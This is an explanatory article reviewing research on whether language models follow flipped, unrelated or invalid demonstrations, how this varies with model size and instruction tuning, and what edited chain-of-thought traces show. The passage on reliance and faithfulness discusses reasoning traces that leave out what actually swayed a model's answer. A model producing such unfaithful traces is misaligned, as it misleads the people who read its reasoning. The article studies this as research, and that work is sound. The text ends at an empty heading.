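# Do larger language models follow contradictory or edited demonstrations, and what does this show about chain-of-thought reasoning?

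## What are demonstrations in a prompt, and how are they edited or contradicted?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training on a very large body of writing sets its parameters, the numbers that determine which word is likely to come next. A user steers the trained model with a prompt, the text it continues. Prompts often contain solved examples of the task, called demonstrations (many papers say "exemplars"). For example, someone who wants film reviews sorted can list several reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and end with a new, unlabeled review. The model's continuation is its answer.

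Some researchers deliberately make the demonstrations wrong, either by swapping labels such as "positive" and "negative" or by keeping the answers and corrupting the reasoning that leads to them. Correct demonstrations usually agree with the model's prior, meaning what the model would tend to answer from its training alone. A model that labels a glowing review "positive" after ten correctly labelled reviews may therefore have used all ten or none. If the ten labels are wrong, they conflict with the prior, and the model's answer is evidence of which influenced it more. Researchers corrupt the reasoning for a related purpose. Many models now write out steps before they answer, and it is unclear whether the answer depends on those steps.

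### In-context learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. The paper made "in-context learning" the standard name for learning a task from the prompt without changing the parameters. They tested the model with few-shot prompts, which held as many demonstrations as would fit (typically 10 to 100), one-shot prompts, which held one, and zero-shot prompts, which held only an instruction. In their translation example, the instruction asks for a translation into French, a demonstration pairs "sea otter" with "loutre de mer", and the prompt ends with "cheese" for the model to translate. Across their benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with scale (a model's number of parameters), and few-shot accuracy rose faster.

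"Learning" may be too strong a word for this. Nobody could learn French from a few word pairs, so the demonstrations in that example must mostly indicate which of the model's existing abilities to apply. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns new tasks from the prompt or recognises patterns from its training. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, calls the word "learn" misleading for the same reason, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the process as activating knowledge from pretraining.

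Wrong demonstrations can help show whether a model uses demonstrations only to recognize the task or also learns from them which labels go with which inputs. Suppose a prompt labels good reviews "negative" and bad reviews "positive". A model that only recognizes the task as sentiment classification should still call good reviews positive, while a model that learns the pairing should call them negative. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested models with flipped labels like these, and also with unrelated labels such as "foo" and "bar". They found that large models follow flipped labels and small ones do not. Their demonstrations consisted of an input and a label, with no reasoning in between.

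### Chain-of-thought prompting

The 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting and the 2023 paper on labels have different first authors, both named Wei. Jason Wei was first author on the 2022 paper and second author on the 2023 one. Both papers are cited as "Wei et al." and concern demonstrations and scale, so it is easy to credit one with the other's findings.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues changed the demonstrations from (question, answer) pairs to (question, reasoning, answer) triples. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary demonstration gives only the answer, 11, while theirs first works out that two cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The prompt then asks about a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model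 answered 27 after the ordinary demonstration. After the one with reasoning, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Eight demonstrations of this kind more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary demonstrations. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) traces the idea back to the "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues, which were intermediate computations used mainly with programs.

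"Chain of thought" now refers to two different texts, which causes much of the confusion in this area. One is the rationale, the reasoning inside a demonstration, which a researcher usually writes. The other is the reasoning trace, which the model writes in response to the new question. Either can occur without the other. Appending "Let's think step by step" to a question produces a trace without any demonstrations, and *The Curse of CoT* (2025) used demonstrations without rationales but still asked the model to reason before answering. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long trace before every answer, are often given no demonstrations. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) used zero-shot prompts because some of these models come with advice against few-shot prompts.

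Jason Wei and colleagues suggested that a reasoning trace offers an "interpretable window" into how the model might have reached its answer, though they said nobody could yet fully characterise the computation behind an answer. When they moved the reasoning to after the answer, accuracy on GSM8K fell to roughly the level of ordinary prompting, so the benefit seems to depend on writing the steps first. That result describes average accuracy, however, and in two of the 50 traces they read that had ended in correct answers, the model had reached the answer by luck. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the mechanism behind the method an open question.

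### Where an experimenter can intervene

A short piece of probability helps to keep the experiments apart. Write X for the demonstrations, q for the new question, r for the reasoning trace and a for the answer. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, describe chain-of-thought prompting as

P(r, a | X, q) = P(r | X, q) · P(a | X, q, r)

The left side is the probability that the model writes this trace and then this answer, given the demonstrations and the question. The right side splits it into the probability of the trace and the probability of the answer given the trace. X is a list of triples (qᵢ, rᵢ, aᵢ), each with a question, rationale and answer.

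The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two things produced in sequence, whether or not one causes the other. The last factor is conditioned on X and q as well as r, so a model could take its answer directly from the question, or from the labels in the demonstrations, and write a trace that has no effect on the answer. In that case P(a | X, q, r) would be the same for every r the model might have written.

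An experimenter can therefore edit three things: the answers aᵢ inside X (called "labels" in classification tasks), the rationales rᵢ inside X, and the trace r. The following example is from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022). Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. If they eat 35, how many are left? The table gives a sound version and one edit of each kind.

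| Place of the edit | Text |
|---|---|
| None | Leah has 32 and her sister 42, which makes 32 + 42 = 74. They eat 35, and 74 − 35 = 39. The answer is 39. |
| Label in a demonstration | The same steps, down to 74 − 35 = 39. The answer is 52. |
| Rationale in a demonstration | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. They eat 35; 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39. The answer is 39. |
| The model's own trace | Leah has 32 and her sister 42, which makes 32 + 42 = 64. (The model continues from here.) |

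The corrupted rationale follows the one that Wang and colleagues wrote. Its first step is true but useless, the 6 is unexplained, and the answer is still correct. This is an invalid rationale, meaning that its steps do not lead logically to the answer. Yang and colleagues made a milder edit by swapping the arithmetic operators, plus for minus and times for divided by, and leaving the rest unchanged. The wrong label in the table, 52, illustrates another of their edits, in which they kept the rationale but replaced the answer with a random number. A number has no opposite, so flipping a label in the strict sense requires a task with two possible answers, such as whether a coin is still heads up.

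In both kinds of demonstration edit, Leah's problem is an example in the prompt, and the model has to solve a different problem, such as the one about the apples. In the last row, Leah's problem is the question itself, and the experimenter changes 74 to 64 in the trace the model has begun. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a second model rewrite one sentence of a trace to include a mistake, let the original model write the rest, and then asked for the answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of the population that has at least four. The correct option was 7.2%. With 24% changed to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

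An edit to X can alter both factors of the equation, because it may change which trace the model writes and which answer it gives after any particular trace. A changed answer therefore does not show which factor the edit affected. An edit to r leaves X and q unchanged, so if the experimenter supplies the whole trace, a changed answer must come from the last factor. The version of the test that Lanham and colleagues used isolates that factor slightly less well, since the model writes the rest of the trace itself and may correct the edit.

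### Reliance and faithfulness

An answer relies on a piece of text if changing that text changes the answer. We can therefore test whether an answer relies on the demonstrations X or the reasoning trace r by changing each one separately, without access to the model's internals.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace accurately represents the process that produced the answer, a definition that Lanham and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Nobody can observe that whole process, so experimenters often use a narrower test. They plant an influence, confirm that it changed the answer, and check whether the trace reports it. A trace that omits the influence is unfaithful to that extent, but a trace that reports it could still be wrong about the rest of the process.

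People often confuse whether a model's answer depends on the demonstrations, whether it depends on the reasoning trace, and whether the trace includes what influenced the answer. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with flipped labels, each with a line of reasoning, and the new review is favorable. The model writes that the reviewer enjoyed the acting but seemed bored by the plot, and answers "negative". With correct labels in the prompt, it answers "positive", so the answer depends on the demonstrations. To test whether it also depends on the trace, an experimenter could replace the trace with one that dwells on the praise. The answer may switch to "positive", or it may stay "negative" because the flipped labels affect it directly. In either case, the original trace left out what swayed the answer, since it mentioned the plot but not the labels.

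A trace can also describe the influence of the demonstrations accurately without affecting the answer. It might say that the examples label praise as negative and that the answer will do the same, when the model would have answered "negative" with no trace at all. A model can also rely on its trace regardless of the demonstrations. In Leah's problem with the 64 planted in it, a model that continues to 64 − 35 = 29 and answers 29 relies on its trace, but it might do the same whatever demonstrations came before. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that post-hoc reasoning, which is produced after the answer is already settled, can still be faithful, and that showing a trace is not post-hoc does not establish that it is faithful. They think reasoning that affects the answer has fewer ways of being unfaithful, which seems right but is a weaker claim than the one readers tend to take away.

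### What unchanged accuracy can mean

Many of these experiments report that accuracy barely changed after an edit. The model may have ignored the edited text, or it may have corrected the error. Suppose a model's trace gives 32 + 42 as 64, and the model still answers 39. It may have written 64 − 35 = 29 and then answered 39 anyway, in which case its answer didn't depend on the trace. Or it may have written that 32 + 42 is really 74, redone the subtraction, and taken its answer from the corrected steps. The final answer is the same in both cases, but in the second the model may depend heavily on its trace.

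The same ambiguity affects edits to the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues found that a model given invalid rationales lost only part of the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting and still wrote mostly sound reasoning. They worried that models may rely on prior knowledge and overlook what the prompt contains. Yang and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each successive word. These probabilities were fairly stable with correct demonstrations and fluctuated more with false answers or false rationales, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the model detecting the error. That is a generous reading of one case study, since an odd prompt could disrupt a model's predictions without the model detecting any error. The result does suggest that wrong demonstrations can affect a model in ways that a count of correct answers would not show.

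Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. Of the 800 GSM8K problems that Wang and colleagues used, 196 were answered correctly under only one of the two prompts: 134 with the sound rationales and 62 with the invalid ones. If those two groups had been equal in size, accuracy would have stayed the same even though the edit changed the outcome on many problems. Comparing answers problem by problem reveals these changes, but it doesn't show whether the model disregarded an error or corrected it. Distinguishing the two requires reading the traces for signs of repair, or demanding the answer immediately after the planted mistake, before the model can write a correction.

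## What did Wei et al. find about model size and contradictory demonstrations?

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a widely discussed paper, suggested that the labels in a prompt's demonstrations hardly need to be right. The researchers replaced the labels with random ones and tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations in each prompt. They chose answers with both the direct method, which takes the label that the model finds most probable after the input, and the channel method, which takes the label that makes the input most probable. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

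Making every label wrong did little more harm. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations in multiple choice, though its classification performance fell by nearly 10%. Other edits were more harmful. Replacing the inputs with random sentences mostly lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words mostly lowered them by 5 to 16 points under the direct method. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show a model what kind of text to expect, which labels are available and how to lay out an answer. If so, the model learned during training that a glowing review goes with "positive".

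The reply came within months. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (some papers cite it as Kim et al.), argued that averaging over datasets had hidden large effects. They mainly tested GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on 17 classification datasets, again with 16 demonstrations. To measure how much labels matter, they fitted a straight line

y = β₀ + β₁s

where y is accuracy and s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope β₁ reached 0.309 on average in their set-up, so going from all correct to all wrong would cost about 31 points. Individual datasets ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815. The highest slope was for a hate speech dataset, on which GPT-J fell from 80.5% to 14.0%.

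Part of that fall comes from changes in label frequency. When most of the demonstrations carry the same label, making them wrong also changes how often each label appears, and models are sensitive to those frequencies. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the imbalanced datasets with balanced demonstrations. The slope was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. They also found that the slopes were flattest on datasets where the models could barely beat guessing. If a model can't do a task with correct labels, wrong labels can't lower its accuracy much, so including such tasks makes labels look less important than they are.

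The two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. On a dataset of questions sorted by type, GPT-NeoX scored 67.4% with correct labels, 42.6% with random labels and 21.2% with no demonstrations. Correct labels therefore account for (67.4 − 42.6) / (67.4 − 21.2), or about 54%, of the demonstrations' benefit. Demonstrations with random labels produced the rest, which is the effect Min and colleagues emphasised.

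Neither paper found that models generally adopted the wrong labels. When every demonstration label was wrong, GPT-J's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90% to 49%, about the level of guessing, and GPT-NeoX's fell from 88% to 71%. A model that had learned the reversed labels would have scored far below 50%. Yoo and colleagues also compared five models with 1.5 to 175 billion parameters. Sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose with size but levelled off at about 6 billion parameters.

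### Flipped labels

In a paper posted in March 2023, Wei and colleagues tested 18 models from five families. The families were OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, which was trained on code, and Google's PaLM and its variant Flan-PaLM. InstructGPT and Flan-PaLM had both had instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions.

All seven tasks were classification tasks. Two concerned sentiment, in film reviews and in financial news. In the others, the model had to decide whether a sentence was subjective, what type of answer a question called for, whether two questions were duplicates, whether one sentence followed from another, or whether a comment was hate speech. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, so a task with two labels had 32, twice as many as in the earlier experiments. The default format was just "Input" and "Output", with no description of the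 task. The models were tested on 100 items from each dataset, with a different set of demonstrations for each item.

Wei and colleagues then flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all of them. They left out the question-type task because it has six labels, so no label has an opposite. On a two-label task, flipping half of the labels makes them random, so the midpoint resembles the test by Min and colleagues. Past the midpoint, a model that learns from the demonstrations should reverse its answers.

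Wei et al. scored the answers against the true labels, so an answer that follows the flipped labels counts as wrong. Accuracy well above 50% therefore means the model mostly kept to its prior, and accuracy well below 50% means it mostly adopted the flipped labels.

Larger models did better with correct labels. As the share of flipped labels rose, the accuracy of small models stayed fairly flat, while that of the largest models fell far below 50%. The clearest case was text-davinci-002, the most capable InstructGPT model in the study. Its accuracy over six tasks of 100 items each fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels flipped.

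A model that is right 90.3% of the time and reverses every answer would score 100 − 90.3 = 9.7%. The measured 22.5% is higher, so text-davinci-002 did not reverse everything. If it was equally likely to reverse its right and its wrong answers, the share f that it reversed satisfies

90.3(1 − f) + 9.7f = 22.5

which gives f ≈ 0.84. On that assumption the model followed the demonstrations about five times out of six. The calculation also assumes that every output was one of the two labels. The paper notes that models, small ones especially, occasionally produced something else, such as an attempt to answer a question they were supposed to classify.

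| Models | Parameters | Instruction-tuned? | Accuracy with all labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion (estimates) | No | About 50% at the lowest |
| text-davinci-002 | Not public | Yes | 22.5% |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | No | As low as 31% |
| Flan-PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | Yes | Not below 50% |

The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell to chance but no lower. Wei and colleagues describe this as removing the prior without overriding it. The flipped labels disrupted the models' usual answers but did not replace them with the opposite ones. They consider their results consistent with those of Min and colleagues for models up to the largest GPT-3, and say that only models beyond it override the prior.

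The paper attributes the fall from 90% to 22.5% to text-davinci-002, but Wei et al.'s summary on Google's research blog attributes it to code-davinci-002, the largest Codex model. The finding doesn't depend on which attribution is correct, because the paper counts both among the models that followed flipped labels and describes the pattern as strongest in the InstructGPT family.

### Unrelated labels

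In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues made the prior mostly useless by using unrelated labels, "foo" for negative reviews and "bar" for positive ones. A model doesn't learn in training which kind of review is a "foo", so it can succeed only by working out the pairing from the demonstrations.

This change hurt small models much more than large ones. On the entailment task (whether one sentence follows from another), PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters scored around chance, while the 540-billion version scored well above it. On the same task and on hate speech, the two smaller Codex models were at chance and the largest scored above 80%. Larger models also gained more from additional demonstrations. Even small models could beat chance, however, on film reviews, financial news, subjectivity and question type.

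The choice of labels mattered little. Code-davinci-002 did about as well with numbers, letters or the names of fruit, and swapping which number went with which class usually made no great difference. As a check, Wei and colleagues also scrambled the inputs by mapping words to other random words. Once every word had changed, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost all datasets. The models evidently still needed to understand the reviews, and they used the prompt to link that understanding to an arbitrary label.

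The two experiments gave very different results for text-curie-001, a mid-sized model. When film reviews were labelled "foo" and "bar", it scored 94%, so it could learn a new pairing from 32 demonstrations. With flipped labels on the same task, it followed the demonstrations about 20% of the time, 74 points less often. It kept using "positive" and "negative" with the usual meanings it had already learned.

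The text-curie-001 result is probably the best single piece of evidence in the paper for a conflict between demonstrations and a model's prior. Many of the weaker models may have failed to follow flipped labels simply because they cannot do the task. Text-curie-001 could do the task and could learn labels from a prompt, but it did not follow flipped labels.

### Instruction tuning

Wei et al. tested the effect of instruction tuning directly by comparing PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its tuned version. With unrelated labels, tuning helped on average, most of all in the smallest model. Flan-PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored an average of 9.6 points higher than the untuned version and almost matched the 62-billion PaLM. The effect varied a good deal between tasks, as the tuned 8-billion model was 28 points better on film reviews but 23 points worse on subjectivity.

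With flipped labels, tuning had the opposite effect. PaLM's accuracy fell to 31% when all labels were flipped, while no Flan-PaLM model fell below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves the ability to learn a pairing from the prompt but strengthens the prior even more. This makes sense because the tuning tasks use ordinary labels with their ordinary meanings, so a model gets a lot of practice calling good reviews positive and none calling them negative. The experiment cannot distinguish between a stronger prior and a greater tendency to use the existing one, and Wei and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

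Instruction tuning does not always stop models from following flipped labels, since text-davinci-002 was also tuned and followed them more than any PaLM model did. According to an OpenAI description relayed in the LessWrong discussion *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI fine-tuned it on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score, which differ from the Flan collection of language tasks. The underlying models may also have differed. Wei and colleagues declined to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because they could not establish that tuning was the only difference between them.

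A follow-up paper from Google supports the view that how a model is tuned matters. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained Flan-PaLM further on 22 datasets, with the labels replaced by arbitrary symbols chosen from about 30,000. The prompts also had no instructions, so the model had to infer the task from the demonstrations. The researchers then tested it on flipped labels, which had not appeared in the training. Here they flipped the test labels too, so a high score meant that the model followed the demonstrations. Scores rose by 26.5 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 for the 62-billion one and 34.0 for the 540-billion one.

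Even after those gains, the symbol-tuned models were on average not significantly better than guessing at following flipped labels, although they did much better on some datasets. Untuned PaLM did no better than they did, so it was not reliably following flipped labels on these datasets either. That is hard to reconcile with the 31% it had reached two months earlier. The follow-up used different tasks and only four demonstrations per class, where the first paper had used 16. Either difference could explain the gap, and both suggest that the first result depended more on its conditions than its headline claim implies.

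### How good is the evidence about size?

OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. Wei and colleagues assumed that each named version was larger than the last, which is plausible, but newer versions may also have had different data or training. Size, data or training could therefore explain the difference between an early InstructGPT model and text-davinci-002. Even the GPT-3 sizes are estimates from outside OpenAI.

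GPT-3 raises a further problem. Its largest model has an estimated 175 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the middle PaLM model, yet it did not follow flipped labels. Wei and colleagues grouped it with the "small" models because it behaved like one. If behaviour decides which models count as small, the claim that small models don't follow flipped labels risks being true by definition. The result at least suggests that having many parameters is not enough to make a model follow flipped labels.

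PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three sizes shared the same training data and procedure. Large PaLM models followed flipped labels more than small ones did. This is evidence that scale matters, but it comes from three models in one family and excludes the entailment task, whose prompts were too long for PaLM.

A model that is right half the time will still be right half the time if it reverses all its answers, so its accuracy can't show whether it followed the flipped labels. The largest GPT-3 model was only guessing on entailment and duplicate questions when the labels were correct, so its accuracy on those tasks could not fall below chance. Some of the apparent difference between small and large models is therefore a difference in how well they could do the tasks in the first place. On the subjectivity task, accuracy fell for models of every size. The paper does not explain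 this result, which shows that the point at which a model starts following flipped labels varies with the task.

Sampling error is a lesser concern. With 100 items per dataset, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so small differences between individual curves could easily be due to chance. The average over six datasets has a standard error of about 2 points, which is far smaller than the 68-point fall.

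Wei and colleagues call the ability to override a prior "emergent". They take the word from *Emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), also co-authored by Jason Wei, which applies it to abilities on which models perform close to randomly until they are large enough. This description fits the results for unrelated labels on the entailment task well. It fits the flipped-label results less well, because text-curie-001 followed the flipped labels only about 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

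The last experiment used lists of numbers instead of language. The model had to learn from labelled examples whether a weighted sum of the numbers was above a hidden threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. All three PaLM models managed lists of up to eight numbers, the longest that fitted in their prompts. PaLM was the only family in which size alone varied, and size made little difference to its performance on this task. Wei and colleagues accept that some other factor in the Codex models must be involved.

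These models date from 2020 to 2022, so the result is best read as a finding about that generation. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) supports the part of the result about small models, reporting that models with 1 to 12 billion parameters still could not adopt flipped labels.

### Labels without reasoning

The demonstrations in these experiments contained no rationales, and the models answered directly with a label, so in the earlier notation the experiments measured P(a | X, q), with no trace r. They show that the answers of some large models relied heavily on the labels in the prompt, but they do not test whether those models would have copied bad reasoning from a demonstration, or whether their answers would have depended on their own reasoning.

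In their 2023 paper, Wei et al. mention chain-of-thought prompting only when reviewing earlier work. They cite Wang et al.'s experiment with invalid rationales as a sign that models draw on their priors, and group it with Min et al.'s experiment with random labels. Their own result points the other way for labels, since the largest models did follow the flipped labels in the prompt. This doesn't show that those models would also follow an invalid rationale. Flipping a label changes the answer given in the demonstrations, but Wang et al.'s invalid rationales still end in the correct answer, so a model can copy the answer's format while solving the new problem in its usual way.

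## Has the effect of size held up in later models?

Much of the 2023 evidence came from models whose sizes were secret or which differed in training as well as size. Researchers have since run the same kind of test on open models, whose developers publish parameter counts and often release several sizes. Larger models still tend to follow flipped labels more, but the claim that small models cannot follow them has held up less well.

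### Repeating the test on open models

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024), Shi, Wei and colleagues came closest to repeating the original experiment. They tested Llama models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on five two-label tasks, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. They flipped a growing share of the labels and ran 1,000 test prompts per dataset, ten times as many as Wei et al. The small models' accuracy stayed flat and rarely fell below chance, while the large models' accuracy dropped. The pattern was similar or stronger in the base models, which had no instruction tuning.

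This result supports an effect of size in models whose sizes are known. It does not show where any threshold lies, because the experiment included no model between 13 and 70 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues call the large models less robust to noise, whereas Wei et al. credited them with overriding a prior for the same behaviour. Whether that behaviour is desirable depends on whether the person who wrote the prompt flipped the labels on purpose.

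Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, say their results do not support Wei et al.'s claim that small models keep their predictions when the labels are flipped. They tested Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine classification tasks, using from zero demonstrations to as many as would fit in the prompt. Accuracy, measured against the flipped labels, rose significantly above guessing.

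The study did find a limit to how well models learn flipped labels. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over several labels and low when it is confident of one. Entropy levelled off at a higher value after flipped labels than after correct ones, and adding demonstrations did not close the gap. Model size had no consistent effect on the gap. Between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, the gap shrank from 0.52 to 0.17 on film reviews, stayed at 0.40 on financial news, and grew from 0.75 to 1.00 on news topics. An instruction saying that the labels were flipped helped at first but stopped making a difference as demonstrations accumulated.

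Another experiment by Kossen and colleagues helps explain why a threshold might appear on some tasks and not others. They replaced the labels with random ones and measured how far the log probability of the right label fell. On film reviews, it fell by 0.42, 0.41 and 0.51 in the Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On a task of matching medical questions, it fell by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.29. The two smaller models could barely match the questions even with correct labels, so the jump at 70 billion parameters probably reflects the size at which a model becomes able to do the task. All three models could classify film reviews, and size had only a small effect on that task.

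### The override rate that is always zero

The strongest claim that small models cannot flip labels is in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*. Its author, Anantha Padmanaban Krishna Kumar, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using one, two, four or eight demonstrations. The paper's main measure is a "semantic override rate", which was exactly zero in every condition. If f is the model's answer, y\* the true label and ỹ the label that the flipped demonstrations call for, the rate is

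P(f = y\* and f = ỹ)

For a good review, y\* is "POS" and ỹ is "NEG", and no answer can be both. The tasks with three or four labels have the same problem, because the experiment replaced each label with the next one in a cycle. A model would score zero whether it followed the flipped labels perfectly or ignored them completely. The rate therefore doesn't measure whether small models can flip their labels.

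The paper's accuracy figures are more useful. On a two-label task, every recognised answer matches either the true label or the flipped one, so subtracting the accuracy from 100% gives the share of answers that followed the demonstrations. The table shows that share for film-review sentences and, in the last column, its average over all five two-label tasks (two on film reviews, two on paraphrases and one on hate speech).

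| Model | Film reviews, 4 demonstrations | Film reviews, 8 demonstrations | Five tasks, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 32% | 44% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 31% | 53% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 34% | 63% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 19% | 39% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 48% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 27% | 33% | 47% |
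| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 15% | 18% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 27% | 37% | 40% |

The base Llama model clearly began to follow the flipped labels. It was right on 91.9% of the film reviews after eight correct demonstrations and on 37.4% after eight flipped ones. It reversed about 65% of its answers, by the same calculation that gave 84% for text-davinci-002. Its instruction-tuned version followed the flipped labels less on four of the five tasks, as expected from Wei et al.'s comparison of PaLM with Flan-PaLM.

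Most of the other averages are a little under 50%, which is close to guessing and similar to the GPT-3 result. But the experiment stopped at eight demonstrations, a quarter of the number in Wei et al.'s two-label prompts. On film reviews, every model followed the demonstrations more often with eight than with four. Each prompt also opened with an instruction to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", which favours the labels' ordinary meanings. Wei et al. left such instructions out by default.

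In sorting news into four topics, the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the true label 44% of the time and the shifted label 21%. The other 35% of its answers matched neither, which looks like confusion. The prompts may be partly responsible. The experiment drew demonstrations at random, and if the four topics are equally common, about 38% of eight-demonstration prompts lack at least one of them. The model would then have to infer the missing topic's new label from the pattern of the others.

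These figures support neither a threshold nor a gradual rise. The Gemma models, the only family compared at three sizes, followed the flipped labels 47%, 29% and 40% of the time, from smallest to largest. The smallest model's figure is high partly because it guessed on tasks it could not do well.

### Models of about one billion parameters

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reach the opposite conclusion about even smaller models. They compared seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Three were transformers, the usual design, which uses attention to look back at every earlier word. Two were state-space models, which instead carry forward a running summary of the text, and two were hybrids. With 4 to 32 demonstrations, all seven improved at giving the flipped labels, and the models with attention generally improved most.

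The researchers divided their tasks into two kinds. In contextual understanding tasks, such as classifying sentiment or detecting hate speech, the model interprets a passage and chooses a label. In knowledge retrieval tasks, such as naming a country's capital, it recalls a fact. They flipped labels only in the contextual understanding tasks, consistently replacing each correct option with a wrong one.

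This restriction matters because flipped labels follow a rule that the model can apply to new cases. After a few demonstrations that pair praise with "negative", it can label any new review by the same rule. If the demonstrations instead paired France with Madrid and Japan with Lima, the model could not infer which wrong city to give for Kenya. The results therefore concern the meaning of a small set of labels, and do not show that a model of this size would set aside facts it had learned.

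The word "improved" also needs care, because Wang, Tse and Zhu compared each model with its own score without demonstrations, not with chance. A model with a strong prior starts with a very low score on flipped labels. For example, the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model in *Semantic Anchors* classified 90.4% of film reviews correctly with no demonstrations, so it would have scored 9.6% against flipped labels. After eight flipped demonstrations it would have scored 52.6%, which is a gain of 43 points but barely better than chance, so the two papers could report the same result differently, one as learning and the other as failure.

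Mamba2, a state-space model, and Zamba2, a hybrid, show the problem most clearly. They gained little or nothing from correct demonstrations but gained from flipped ones. A model could produce that pattern without learning the new labels. For example, a model that scores 60% without demonstrations would score 40% by the flipped labels. If demonstrations merely reduced it to guessing, at 50%, it would lose 10 points with correct labels and gain 10 with flipped ones. The gains grew with the number of flipped demonstrations, which is better evidence of learning, though a longer prompt might also be more disruptive.

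All seven models are about the same size, so the experiment cannot distinguish a threshold from a gradual rise. If the learning is real, it does not require tens of billions of parameters on every task. Wei and colleagues' subjectivity result had already suggested this.

### Prompts in which every label is the same

Labels can override meaning in small models even when no labels are flipped. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), Liu tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. All eight demonstrations carried the same label. When that label was "cat" and the new description was of a dog, the models were right 0% to 12% of the time. With balanced labels, they were right 51% to 86% of the time.

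Following these prompts requires less of the model than following flipped labels. A flipped prompt contains both labels, so the model has to link each one to a kind of input. When every label is "cat", the model only has to repeat it, which isn't an unreasonable guess at the intended task. The order of the demonstrations also mattered. One demonstration with the other label restored accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last but had no effect if it came first. Kossen and colleagues similarly found that when the meaning of the labels changed partway through a prompt, models gave more weight to the labels nearest the question.

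Liu proposes that models treat the labels they have seen as the only permitted answers. When the demonstrations used various nonsense labels, such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to those labels and less than 0.2% to "dog". The pattern was weaker with real words. In a version with four animals, Liu removed "dog" from the demonstrations and then described dogs. Pythia-1B almost never answered "dog", but Llama-3.2-1B did 44% of the time and Qwen3-8B 46%.

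Liu says that larger models show stronger fixation, because the gap between balanced and one-label prompts was widest in Qwen3-8B, at 86 points. But Qwen3-8B scored 0% with one-label prompts, as did three smaller models, and its gap was wider because it did better with balanced labels. Liu acknowledges that the claim about size rests on a single 8-billion-parameter model. The results support neither a size threshold for following demonstrations nor a gradual rise with size.

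### Larger numbers of demonstrations

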